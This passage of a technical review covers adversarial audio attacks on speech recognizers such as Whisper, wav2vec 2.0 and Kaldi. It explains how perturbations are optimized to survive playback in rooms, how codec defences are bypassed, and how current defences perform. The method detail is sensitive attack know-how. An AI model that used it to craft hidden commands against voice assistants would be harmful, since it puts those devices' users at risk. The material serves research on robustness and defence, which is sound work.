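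The echo of earlier sound can be strong. A room's reverberation time, $T_{60}$, is how long the sound level takes to fall by 60 decibels. If it is 0.42 seconds, the echo loses only about 3 decibels from one frame to the next. If the echo starts at about the level of the direct sound, then 0.2 seconds after a loud syllable it is still only 29 decibels below the syllable. The perturbations in Carlini and Wagner's first attack peaked 31 decibels below the speech on average. So the echo of earlier speech can interfere with a perturbation of that size, as can the perturbation's own echo.

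A room filters speech and perturbation in the same way, since $h * (x + \delta)$ equals $h * x + h * \delta$, but speech survives much better. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a playback test in which the recognizer got only 7.45% of words wrong when the speech had no added perturbation. Speech survives because it is redundant and recognizers learn from many recordings made in echoing rooms, whereas an ordinary perturbation depends on exact sample values that playback changes. People also cope with noisy rooms by using two ears, differences in pitch, and context, as Abdullah and colleagues note.

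An adversarial perturbation is harder to preserve when it is played through the air than when it is printed and photographed. A camera lens sends light from different directions to different pixels, so a printed perturbation may come out blurred, tilted or badly lit, but its parts keep the same neighbours. A single microphone adds together all the sound that arrives at the same moment, including echoes of sound that left the loudspeaker a quarter of a second earlier.

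Convolution can't describe noise suppression, automatic volume control or the distortion of a small loudspeaker at full volume, because their effect on one part of the sound depends on the rest of it. A fixed $h$ is also accurate only if nobody moves. An attacker can't control where the recognizer's first frame begins, so attacks meant for playback need the random padding that Dörr and colleagues tested.

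### Training a perturbation against many rooms

An attacker who knew $h$ could treat the room as one more processing step in front of the recognizer and compute gradients through it. The calculation is easy, because changing sample $m$ of the audio changes sample $k$ of the recording by $h(k-m)$ times as much. But $h$ depends on the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, the furniture and the people present, so the attacker can't know it in advance.

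The usual solution comes from image research. In 2017 Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from almost every viewpoint. They had optimized its surface for many possible views at once, a method called expectation over transformations. For sound, impulse responses take the place of views:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim H}\big[\ell(f(h * (x+\delta)),\, t)\big] + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

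$H$ is the range of rooms the attacker wants to cover, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The attacker can't compute this average exactly, so they estimate it from a sample of rooms. Optimizing for the average strengthens features of the perturbation that help in most rooms, but not those that help in one room and hurt in the next. The perturbation usually has to be louder to work across rooms.

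According to *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020), each of the early over-the-air attacks had a limitation. CommanderSong had to be adjusted to the particular loudspeaker and recording device. Yakura and Sakuma (2019) needed access to the room so they could play the audio there while optimizing it. Szurley and Kolter tested their attack in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs reflections, so their test was close to feeding the file in directly. Qin and colleagues avoided depending on any one room by optimizing over many simulated ones, but their examples worked only in simulation.

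### Imperio

Imperio, the attack that Schönherr and colleagues built, was meant to work in rooms the attacker had never seen. They had white-box access to Kaldi. The attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a random box-shaped room, 2 to 15 metres long and wide and 2 to 5 metres high, with a reverberation time of up to one second. Place the loudspeaker and the microphone at random inside it, and simulate the impulse response.
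2. Put the convolution in front of Kaldi's feature extraction as an extra layer, and take ten gradient steps towards the target text.
3. Check the transcript in a test room, which is a simulated one drawn at the start. If it matches the target exactly, stop. Otherwise return to step 1, for up to 2,000 rounds.

The researchers then played 20 adversarial examples five times each in a laboratory with adjustable reverberation, measuring about 8 by 7 metres. The loudspeaker stood about 3 metres from the microphone. They discarded examples that exceeded the range of a sound file because these would not play properly. The table gives the word error rate (WER) against the target text and the number of examples that produced the target exactly. The columns differ in how much of each impulse response the attack simulated.

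| Reverberation time | 512 samples | 1,024 samples | 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2%, 5 of 20 | 34.9%, 5 of 20 | 33.3%, 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 s | 68.9%, 1 of 20 | 56.4%, 2 of 20 | 42.0%, 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 s | 91.6%, none | 88.0%, none | 68.7%, 2 of 20 |

The shortest simulation, 512 samples, covers only 32 milliseconds, while 8,192 samples cover about half a second. Simulating the longer echo lowered the WER in every condition, and the improvement was greatest where the real echo was longer. The pattern in the number of exact matches is less clear. That number fell from five to two at the shortest reverberation time, but with only 20 examples, a difference that size could easily be chance.

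The longer simulation also made the perturbation louder. The average segmental signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) fell from 7.6 to 3.2 decibels, measured after applying the room's response because that is what people in the room would hear. Computing the attack for ten seconds of audio took about 80 minutes with 512 samples and four times as long with 8,192. When Schönherr and colleagues used hearing thresholds to hide the perturbation, the segmental SNR rose to between 5.5 and 11.5 decibels, but the WER in the least reverberant setting was at least 62.7%. Only two examples reached the target, both with the 8,192-sample simulation.

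Most examples failed, but Schönherr and colleagues argue that this matters little because an attacker can compute several, test them and use the best one. That argument makes sense for someone who wants to play a single command and has a similar system to practise on, but it is weaker for an attack on a particular recording, such as a song already on the radio.

They also tried three ordinary rooms, first with a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone and then with something in the way. For the second setup, they put the loudspeaker under a table in the lecture and meeting rooms, and outside the office with the door open.

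| Room | Reverberation time | Distance with clear path | WER with clear path | WER without clear path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 0.80 s | 2.9 m | 40.0% | 71.3% |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 0.74 s | 1.9 m | 55.3% | 62.0% |
| Office, 31 m² | 0.64 s | 3.7 m | 74.0% | 82.7% |

(The distances are calculated from the positions the researchers give.) The attack worked best in the room with the longest reverberation time, which surprised the researchers. The office had the shortest reverberation time but also the greatest distance, which may partly explain the poor result there. Distance doesn't explain why the attack worked better in the lecture room than in the meeting room. In a separate test at 1 to 6 metres, the WER generally rose with distance, but without hearing thresholds it fell again at the longer distances. So neither reverberation time nor distance is enough to predict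 how well an attack will work in a given room.

The researchers also compared Imperio with a version adapted to the laboratory, which drew from a narrower range of rooms and used an impulse response measured there as its test. The general version had lower word error rates for speech, music and birdsong, and they concluded that knowing the room doesn't help an attacker. But each version produced six exact matches out of 60. The adapted version also never trained on a room of the right height, because it drew ceiling heights of 3 to 5 metres and the real ceiling was at about 2.8 metres. The experiment shows that an attacker can sometimes succeed without knowing the room, but not that accurate knowledge would be useless.

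### The same idea on wav2vec 2.0

Schönherr and colleagues expected their method to work on end-to-end recognizers, since it needs only gradients. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, applied a similar method to wav2vec 2.0. He generated more than 700 variants of a simulated living room, with a box for the sofa and one wall of cloth for the curtain, and optimized the perturbation over all of them at every step. A filter simulated the loudspeaker and microphone, and random silence shifted the audio in time. A penalty with weight λ pushed the perturbation below the hearing threshold, and he increased λ each time the recognizer output the exact target in every simulated room.

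He then played the result through a small JBL Go 3 loudspeaker and recorded it with the built-in microphone of a ThinkPad laptop, ten times for each setting. With λ at 0.15, leaving out parts of the simulation had these effects:

| Simulated during optimization | Exact matches in 10 plays | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 9% |
| Everything except the device filter | 2 | 20% |
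| Everything except the time shifts | 1 | 24% |
| Everything except the rooms | 0 | 87% |

Leaving out the rooms ruined the attack, which is good evidence that echo is the main obstacle. The smaller differences are much less certain, because each row describes repeated plays of a single piece of audio, and four successes in ten plays are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%. The device filter let through everything from 50 to 8,000 hertz, and wav2vec 2.0 takes audio with nothing above 8,000 hertz, so the filter removed little except very deep sounds. It is hard to see why leaving it out should halve the success rate.

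Protopopov was surprised that hiding the perturbation made the attack more reliable. Without the penalty, none of the ten plays matched and the WER was 44%. But the audio with the penalty went through many more optimization steps, taking 11.5 hours to produce instead of one. The extra steps may explain the improvement, and the experiment did not include an equally long run without the penalty. He stopped after 10,000 steps, just over two days of computing, because each further increase in λ took far longer than the last. The perturbation was still audible as noise.

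### Modelling the devices as well

Simulating a room is easy, but the simulation contains no real loudspeaker or microphone. One of two common ways to get closer to real playback is to use impulse responses measured in actual rooms. AudioShield, the privacy tool from *Whispering Under the Eaves*, trains on 615 of these responses from two existing collections. It alters speech inside a speech-synthesis network instead of adding noise to the waveform, then convolves the output with a measured response.

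The other way is to train a neural network to imitate playback. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* for attacks on speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. They trained the network on 9,000 pairs of clean and replayed recordings, with a code for the loudspeaker and phone used. Such a network can in principle learn the distortions that convolution misses.

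The learned simulator helped with attacks on RawNet, which takes the raw waveform as input. White-box attacks on RawNet succeeded every time with digital files, but after playback they succeeded only 33.5% of the time without the simulator and 66.9% with it. Attacks on ECAPA, which uses MFCCs, succeeded after playback almost every time with or without the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the front end, because MFCCs imitate human hearing and change less when the sound is distorted. That is plausible, and it would mean that recognizers with a raw-waveform input, such as wav2vec 2.0, are harder to attack through the air. But RawNet was the only raw-waveform system they tried, and it differs from the others in more than its input.

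Their results also varied with the devices used. In the same room and at the same distance, the success rate against RawNet without the simulator ranged from 21.6% to 48.3% depending on the loudspeaker and the phone. The rate was lowest with the most expensive loudspeaker and highest with the mid-priced one, so better equipment didn't explain the difference.

### Why the results cannot be compared

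The table below brings together five tests in which researchers played adversarial audio through a real loudspeaker.

| Test | Distance and angle | Room | Devices | Size of test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schönherr and colleagues, main test | About 3 m | Laboratory, 8 × 7 × 2.8 m | Loudspeaker and microphone, models not named | 20 examples, 5 plays each | Exact target text | At best 5 of 20 |
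| Protopopov | Not given | Not described | JBL Go 3, ThinkPad laptop | 1 example per setting, 10 plays | Exact target text | At best 4 of 10 plays |
| Liao and colleagues | Distance not given, phone facing loudspeaker | One indoor setting | Loudspeaker, smartphones | 100 utterances | Rise in WER | 78.23%, against 7.45% for unaltered speech |
| *Whispering Under the Eaves* | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 m | 5.44 × 3.56 × 2.99 m | ASUS laptop, Redmi phone and iPhone | 10 examples, best of 3 plays | More than 50% of characters wrong | 3 to 10 of 10 |
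| Wang and colleagues | 0.3 m, 90° | Soundproof studio | 3 loudspeakers, 3 phones | 584,383 recordings | System accepts the clip as the target speaker | 33.5% to 100% for white-box attacks without the simulator |

The table omits playback level because there is so little to report. Liao and colleagues kept the volume fixed but don't say how loud it was, and the accounts of Imperio, the wav2vec attack and the studio recordings include nothing about volume. Playback level matters because playing the same file more loudly raises the speech and the perturbation above the room's background noise, but can also make a small loudspeaker distort.

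The first two tests used targeted attacks with white-box access. Liao and colleagues used a public speech model to build an untargeted attack, which changes the model's internal features and turns them back into audio. AudioShield is also untargeted in use, and is designed for systems whose internals its user can't see. Both attacks have an easier goal than a targeted attack, so the high figures in the middle of the table don't show that they survive playback better than Imperio.

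The rule for counting successes can by itself greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose an adversarial example works in 40% of plays, as Protopopov's best one did, and the plays are independent. If the researcher counts every play, the success rate is 40%. If the researcher counts only the best of three plays, it rises to $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%, and with five plays it is 92%. Schönherr and colleagues played each example five times but don't say how many of the five had to be correct.

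Keeping the best of three plays is also an odd way to test a privacy tool, because someone who wants to keep a conversation private needs the protection to work the first time, whereas an attacker with a malicious command can try again.

AudioShield's test also counts a case as a success only if the voice assistant returns some text. One rival method scored 0 of 10 at every distance on Amazon's Alexa because its audio was so noisy that Alexa returned nothing. If an empty transcript counted as protection, it would have scored 30 of 30. Raina and colleagues treated an empty transcript as the goal of their attack on Whisper. Both rules are defensible, since speech too noisy for a person to follow isn't useful protection, but they would rank the methods differently.

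Attacks can differ even more in their goals. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* describes music that a speech translator turns into a chosen sentence, such as "Are you insane?". The researchers simulate playback distortions while a music generator composes the piece, so that the attack could still work if someone played the music aloud at an international conference. They want a translation with a particular meaning, possibly in several languages. An exact-match rule would reject translations that do the same harm in other words.

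The phrase "over the air" can mean different things. In a further test of AudioShield, a loudspeaker played ordinary speech, a microphone 50 centimetres away recorded it, and the software altered the recording before passing it on, so the perturbation itself never travelled through the air. The location still affected the results. With a laptop as the recording device and 30 clips in each place, protection against one commercial recognizer was 73% in a bedroom, 77% outdoors and 93% in a meeting room.

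Physical attacks on image classifiers are no more standardized than speech attacks played through the air. Athalye and colleagues made a solid turtle that had to fool a classifier from many sides. In the same year, Evtimov and colleagues altered road signs with stickers that people could see but would probably ignore. Testing the turtle requires a choice of viewpoints and lighting, and testing the signs requires a range of distances. Neither test has an obvious counterpart to the eight-level limit on pixel changes that Mądry and colleagues used. The orderly comparisons in image research come mostly from digital files, so it would be unfair to compare them with speech played in a room and conclude that speech researchers are careless. Speech is still at a disadvantage because voice assistants depend on microphones, which makes playback the normal case for many attacks on them.

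### Shared recordings for speaker verification

The closest thing to a shared resource is AdvSV 2.0, a dataset that Wang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 629,735 samples totalling about 800 hours, and 93% of them are recordings of adversarial audio played through a loudspeaker. The researchers attacked four speaker verification systems, used every combination of three loudspeakers and three phones, and labelled each sample with the attack, the system and the devices. Someone with a new method for detecting adversarial audio can test it on these recordings without needing any playback equipment.

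It doesn't settle the matter for transcription, first because the perturbations push a similarity score over a threshold so that the system accepts one person as another. They weren't designed to change words, so a recognizer that transcribes them correctly hasn't resisted an attack. The decision is also a single yes or no, not a whole sentence.

The acoustic conditions are also unusually easy. Wang and colleagues used a soundproof studio to keep out background noise and study the devices, and they fixed the distance at 0.3 metres to limit the number of combinations. These choices are sensible for that purpose, but they leave out most of what makes playback difficult in a home or an office. White-box attacks on three of the four systems were no less successful after playback. Most of Imperio's examples failed when played at ten times the distance in rooms with a normal echo.

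A similar dataset of replayed adversarial audio for transcription would contain only the attacks that existed when someone made it. Researchers could use it to test a new defence or detector, or to see whether old attacks transfer to a new recognizer, but to test a new attack they would have to play new sounds in a real room or simulate the playback. Image researchers avoid this limitation by sharing clean pictures, for which anyone can compute new perturbations.

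### What a standard test would fix

A useful standard would not have to choose the one correct room. It would have to specify enough for another team to repeat the test, and it would have to be cheap enough that people use it. From the results above, it would need at least the following:

- The recordings, the target texts and their lengths, the exact version of the recognizer, and its decoder.
- The distance and angle between loudspeaker and microphone, with one short and one longer distance.
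- The room's size, its reverberation time and its background noise level.
- The loudspeaker and the recording device, and whether noise suppression and automatic volume control are switched on.
- The playback level in decibels, measured at the microphone.
- A limit on the size of the perturbation, and whether it applies to the file or to the sound in the room.
- The number of examples and of plays, with the share of successful plays reported separately from the share of examples that worked at least once.

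A standard test would also need controls, which are the easiest part to include but are often missing. The most basic control is to play the unaltered recordings through the same equipment. Liao and colleagues did this and showed that their devices and room account for only a small part of the 78.23% error rate. Otherwise, poor recording by the phones could have explained the errors.

In AudioShield's test, two of the rival methods did better against some assistants at 20 centimetres than at 10. According to the paper, the assistants still got most of the words right at 10 centimetres, but at 20 centimetres background noise caused enough extra errors to push the result past the 50% mark. The test therefore credits the perturbation with errors that noise helped to cause. Subtracting the error rate for unaltered speech at the same distance would remove some of this credit, but not all of it,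 because noise and perturbation may cause more errors together than the sum of what each causes alone.

Targeted attacks also need a different control, because a room that makes transcription unreliable makes it harder for the attacker to get every word right. The control is a normal recording of someone reading the target sentence, played through the same loudspeaker. If the recognizer transcribes this recording correctly in only half of the plays, an adversarial example that works 40% of the time is close to the practical limit. If it transcribes the recording correctly every time, the same 40% means that playback makes the attack fail in most plays. Neither Protopopov nor Schönherr and colleagues report such a control, so we can't tell which case applies to their results.

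### Simulated rooms and real ones

Simulation is the obvious basis for a standard test because it is repeatable. Every team could convolve its adversarial audio with the same room impulse responses, add the same recorded noise and feed the result to the same recognizer. Nobody would need a laboratory, and simulating a hundred rooms would take little more work than simulating one. The two collections that AudioShield draws on already contain several hundred measured impulse responses.

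An attack that succeeds in simulation can fail in a real room. Protopopov's procedure raised λ only when wav2vec 2.0 output the exact target in all of the more than 700 simulated rooms. The attack worked perfectly by that measure, but in reality it worked in four of ten plays at the best setting and in none at the other settings without a penalty. Part of the gap may come from overfitting, since he optimized and checked the audio on the same simulated rooms. The rest presumably comes from the devices, the background noise and details of the real room that a simulated box with a sofa doesn't capture.

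The designers of a simulated test would therefore have to keep some impulse responses secret, or at least forbid attackers to optimize on them, just as image researchers keep test pictures separate from training pictures. They should use measured responses for the final score even if the attacker trained on simulated ones. Learned simulators like Wang and colleagues' could add the effects of the devices, although a simulator trained on only nine device combinations in a studio may be inaccurate for others.

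Real playback includes everything the simulation leaves out, but another team can't reproduce it exactly. Furniture moves, phones receive software updates that change their audio processing, and manufacturers discontinue loudspeaker models. A test in one real room may also be weak evidence of how an attack will perform in another, as Imperio's results in the lecture room and the office suggest.

Researchers could combine the two methods by comparing attacks on a fixed set of held-out impulse responses, then playing a small random sample of the same examples in at least two real rooms and reporting both results. If the simulated ranking of attacks agreed with the real one across several teams, later studies could rely on simulation for most comparisons. If it didn't, the disagreements would show which part of the channel the simulation gets wrong. This would add little work, since 20 five-second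 examples and their unaltered versions, each played five times in two rooms, come to about half an hour of audio.

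## Defences that change the audio or the model

A defender can retrain the recognizer so that perturbations affect it less, clean the audio before transcription, or add random noise and combine several transcripts. All three help against an attacker who doesn't expect them. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, is a harder test. A defence should also preserve accuracy on ordinary speech, because users of a voice assistant would notice extra errors every day, while most will never encounter an attack.

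### Adversarial training and its cost

Mądry and colleagues made their image classifier more resistant by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the perturbation within the limit ε that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on a batch, updates the parameters θ once, and then needs new perturbations because the old ones are no longer the worst for the updated model.

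With ten PGD steps, each training update takes eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, ten for the attack and one for the training itself. *TransferBreaker* reports that fine-tuning Whisper medium on 30 hours of Polish speech with one consumer graphics card took 0.42 hours per pass through the data normally, and 2.91 hours with standard adversarial training. The increase is about sevenfold rather than elevenfold, probably because an attack step needs the gradient only for the audio and not for the model's parameters. The TransferBreaker method, which also attacks the public model, took 5.20 hours per pass, or about a day for the whole fine-tuning.

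The extra computing time is easily manageable for a company that adapts a public model, but it is a more serious problem for whoever builds the public model. At the speeds above, one pass through Whisper's 680,000 hours of audio would take about 66,000 hours on one such card instead of about 9,500.

Adversarial training had shown promise for images, but Abdullah and colleagues argued in 2020 that it would not suit voice systems. It lowers accuracy on normal recordings, which makes a commercial product worse. They also expected it to fail against signal-processing attacks, whose changes disappear when the recognizer extracts its features. The network then receives nearly the same numbers for the altered and unaltered recordings, so training cannot teach it to tell them apart.

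The argument about features applies to fewer attacks than its proponents suggest. A recognizer with no randomness can produce a different transcript only when its features differ. The argument therefore works for hidden commands, where a noise has nearly the same features as a spoken command. It doesn't work for the Kenansville attack, which leaves speech sounding normal but changes the transcript, so the features must differ.

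### What adversarial fine-tuning has achieved

The objection that adversarial training reduces accuracy has more support. In the TransferBreaker experiments, standard adversarial training added about four percentage points to the average word error rate (WER) on unaltered speech. Still, in all twelve combinations of model and language, the adversarially trained recognizer made fewer errors than the public model it started from. An organization that fine-tunes this way therefore gets only part of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning would give.

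Some of the lost accuracy comes back when the audio is poor. The researchers added babble noise to the Polish test recordings at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 15 decibels, and separately compressed the original recordings with a mobile-phone codec. In the table, the WER before the slash is for ordinary fine-tuning and the WER after it is for fine-tuning with TransferBreaker.

| Model | Unaltered speech | Babble noise | Phone compression |
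|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 9.6% / 12.0% | 12.9% / 13.2% | 17.8% / 15.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 12.2% / 16.8% | 22.6% / 20.7% | 29.1% / 25.1% |
| MMS-1B | 8.9% / 10.7% | 15.6% / 14.1% | 20.1% / 17.2% |

Adversarial training might therefore improve everyday accuracy for a service that mainly transcribes phone calls. The researchers tested only one noise level and one compression setting, so the service would need to check this on real calls.

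Training on ordinary noise can also help against attacks. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, trained DeepSpeech 2 for one extra pass on speech with random noise added. The Carlini-Wagner attack still reached its targets, but the average SNR fell from 27 to 19 decibels, so the perturbation had to be about two and a half times as strong. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, trained each of four recognizer architectures on unaltered speech, on speech with speed changes, and on speech with speed changes, background noise and reverberation. They also found that training with noise made recognizers more robust to attacks.

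Neither kind of training stops an attacker who has the trained model. In *TransferBreaker*'s white-box test, which used 50 PGD steps and an SNR of at least 27 decibels, recognizers with standard adversarial training had word error rates of 54% to 62%, and those trained with TransferBreaker were within 0.6 percentage points of them. Undefended versions of the same recognizers had error rates of 84% to 110% even under attacks built on the public model, which are normally weaker. Adversarial training therefore prevents many errors, but the transcripts are still useless because more than half the words are wrong.

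The test covers only untargeted attacks, and a longer attack might have done more damage. But the test measures transcription, which Mousavi and colleagues did not do when they made speech encoders more robust.

### Cleaning the audio

Input cleaning puts a transformation $C$ in front of the recognizer, which then transcribes $C(x+\delta)$ instead of $x+\delta$. It needs no retraining and works with any recognizer. The simplest versions filter out high frequencies or compress the recording as an MP3. When Olivier and Raj put MP3 compression in front of DeepSpeech 2, the Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded but needed a louder perturbation, with an SNR of 16 decibels instead of 27.

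A more ambitious method regenerates the speech with a vocoder, a network that produces a waveform from a compressed description of speech, usually a Mel spectrogram (the filter-bank features of successive frames). Because the vocoder learned from natural speech, it may not reproduce the odd details that make up a perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* tested this in 2021 with the WaveGAN vocoder against Qin and colleagues' masked attack. In some tests, the researchers had also trained the recognizer on noisy speech.

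| Recognizer and defence | WER on unaltered speech | Under attack: WER against true text | Under attack: WER against target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| DeepSpeech 2, vocoder, noisy training | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, attacker also has the vocoder | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Transformer | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
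| Transformer, vocoder | 5.3% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| Transformer, vocoder, noisy training | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

When the attacker didn't know about the vocoder, the last combination removed the target from the output and recovered most of the true words. It barely reduced accuracy on ordinary speech.

The fourth row shows how much this protection depended on the attacker not accounting for the vocoder. A vocoder is a neural network, so an attacker who has a copy can compute gradients through the vocoder and the recognizer together. Under this joint attack, the recognizer again got almost every true word wrong. It still didn't output the attacker's phrase, which the researchers count as a partial success for the defence. But their attack on DeepSpeech 2 ran for at most 125 steps, and a longer one might have reached the target. They did not try a joint attack on the Transformer because it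 required too much computation, so it is unknown how its 15.8% result would change.

A newer way to clean audio is to use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from speech in many small steps. The defender first adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses the model to remove both. AudioPure, a defence of this type, appears in a comparison below.

### Neural codecs

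Neural codecs are networks that compress audio to very low bitrates. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested three as a defence for small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and found that the benefit depends heavily on how the attacker handles the codec.

A neural codec's encoder turns the audio into vectors, and the codec rounds each vector using codebooks, which are learned lists of permitted vectors. It picks the entry in the first codebook nearest to the vector, then the entry in the next codebook nearest to the remainder, and so on. The decoder adds up the entries and turns the sum back into sound.

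An example with single numbers shows why a codec might remove a perturbation. Suppose the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second contains −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The codec replaces 0.87 with 1, the nearest value in the first codebook, then corrects the difference of −0.13 with −0.1, the nearest value in the second. The result is 0.9. If a perturbation raises the original value to 0.88, the result is still 0.9. With more codebooks, the codec preserves finer detail in the speech, but also more of the perturbation.

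Prescott and colleagues began with PGD attacks that ignored the codec. They allowed each sample to change by at most 0.001, on a scale where the loudest sample is 1.

| Cleaning method | WER, Whisper | WER, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The last three are neural codecs. Without an attack or a codec, the error rates were 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0. Older compression harmed wav2vec 2.0 more than the attack did, while the neural codecs helped both recognizers. Several tests also suggested that a medium number of codebooks works best, enough to preserve the speech but too few to preserve the perturbation.

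An attacker can't easily optimize through the codec because rounding gives the same output for a range of inputs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A standard workaround runs the real codec but computes the gradient as if the codec had left the audio unchanged. Prescott and colleagues combined this with averaging over slightly noisy copies, and the neural codecs seemed to resist the attack very well. Even when the attacker could change each sample by 0.005, Whisper's error rate was only about 7% with each of the three codecs.

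That result is suspicious. The attacker who knew about the codec could change each sample five times as much as the attacker who ignored it, but caused fewer errors in Whisper. The attacker with the larger allowance could always have used the other attacker's perturbation, so the low error rate reflects a poor search. Prescott and colleagues confirmed that the loss barely moved during the optimization.

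Their better attack replaces rounding with a weighted average. For a value $r$ and the codebook entries $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, the weight of entry $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\lVert r-e_j\rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_{l}\exp(-\lVert r-e_l\rVert^2/\tau)}.$$

Nearby entries get more weight, and a small change in $r$ now changes the result slightly, which gives the attacker a useful gradient. The attack gradually lowers τ, so the average approaches true rounding. The researchers then tested the finished perturbation on the real codec.

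This attack generally caused the most errors, and the advantage of a medium number of codebooks largely disappeared. Extra codebooks now helped with some combinations of codec and recognizer and made little difference with others. Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for lowering τ throughout rather than tuning it for each codec, so their attack isn't the worst case either. They tested only untargeted attacks, and a codec may be more useful against an attacker who needs the recognizer to output particular words.

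### Attacks that don't add noise

Adversarial training and cleaning usually assume that the attacker adds a small signal to the waveform. Liao and colleagues avoided that assumption in June 2026. Their attack passes the speech through WavLM, a public speech encoder, changes the resulting features and uses a vocoder to turn them back into sound:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x)+\delta).$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $V$ is the vocoder, and δ is a change to the features whose norm is at most about a tenth of the features' own norm. The attack uses 50 gradient steps to make the correct transcript less likely on Whisper small, with two penalties to limit jittery features and extra high-frequency sound. It takes about ten seconds per recording.

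The vocoder generates a new waveform, so its samples can differ widely from the original's even when the two recordings sound alike. The new waveform can therefore lie far outside the small region around the original that adversarial training covers. Cleaning methods also have less to remove, because the errors come from changes to the speech itself rather than from added noise.

Liao and colleagues compared their attack with others on English recordings. All the attacks used the ordinary Whisper small, without knowledge of the defences. The table gives the WER, with a range across four versions of Whisper small given different kinds of adversarial training.

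| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 78.3% |
| Clip that silences Whisper | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 79.5% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 78.6% |

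(VMI-FGSM is an iterative gradient attack designed to transfer well. WaveGuard transforms the audio to disrupt perturbations, and the silencing clip is Raina and colleagues' attack.)

Most of the defences appear to work very well against PGD, and adversarial training worsens results on ordinary speech by only about one percentage point. But results with the new attack show that success against PGD is little evidence of success against other attacks. The new attack was weaker than VMI-FGSM on the undefended model but caused about twice as many errors as VMI-FGSM in the adversarially trained models. Among the defences that clean the audio, its advantage over VMI-FGSM was large against the low-pass filter and AudioPure but almost absent against WaveGuard and PVP Vote.

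The vocoder alone doesn't explain the errors. When the researchers left out the part of the objective that attacks the recognizer, the WER was only 6.6%. Volunteers who transcribed the altered speech got 5.47% of words wrong, so people could still understand it. Ten volunteers compared originals with altered versions and heard no difference in 86% of pairs. Ten listeners are too few to support a claim of imperceptibility, but enough to show that the attack doesn't simply ruin the recording.

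Results on Chinese speech were similar, with 65% to 67% of characters wrong after adversarial training. One column of that table can't be right as it stands, because with AudioPure, 27.7% of characters are listed as wrong in the unaltered recordings but only 6.0% in those with the silencing clip.

The defenders had not trained on this kind of audio, and Liao and colleagues don't test whether doing so would help, which is the obvious next experiment. Even if it did, the defender would have to anticipate the next way of generating altered speech, and the attack already uses parts that anyone can download. So far the attack has only garbled transcripts, and there is no evidence yet that it can make a recogniser transcribe a chosen sentence.

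### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a certain size, including those from attacks nobody has invented. For an image, the defender makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If a perturbation is much weaker than the noise, noisy copies of the original and the altered picture are hard to tell apart, so the vote should hardly change. (Randomness can also come from the model itself, for instance from its numerical precision, which belongs with detection in the next section.)

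Cohen and colleagues worked out the exact limit in 2019. Suppose the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes on the unaltered picture. After a perturbation δ, its share is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label is certain to win as long as this is above one half, which means that $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ must stay below

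$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If the label gets 90% of the votes, the guarantee covers perturbations with a norm of up to 1.28σ, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28. A perturbation of norm σ could reduce the label's share to 61% at worst, and one of norm 1.28σ to 50%.

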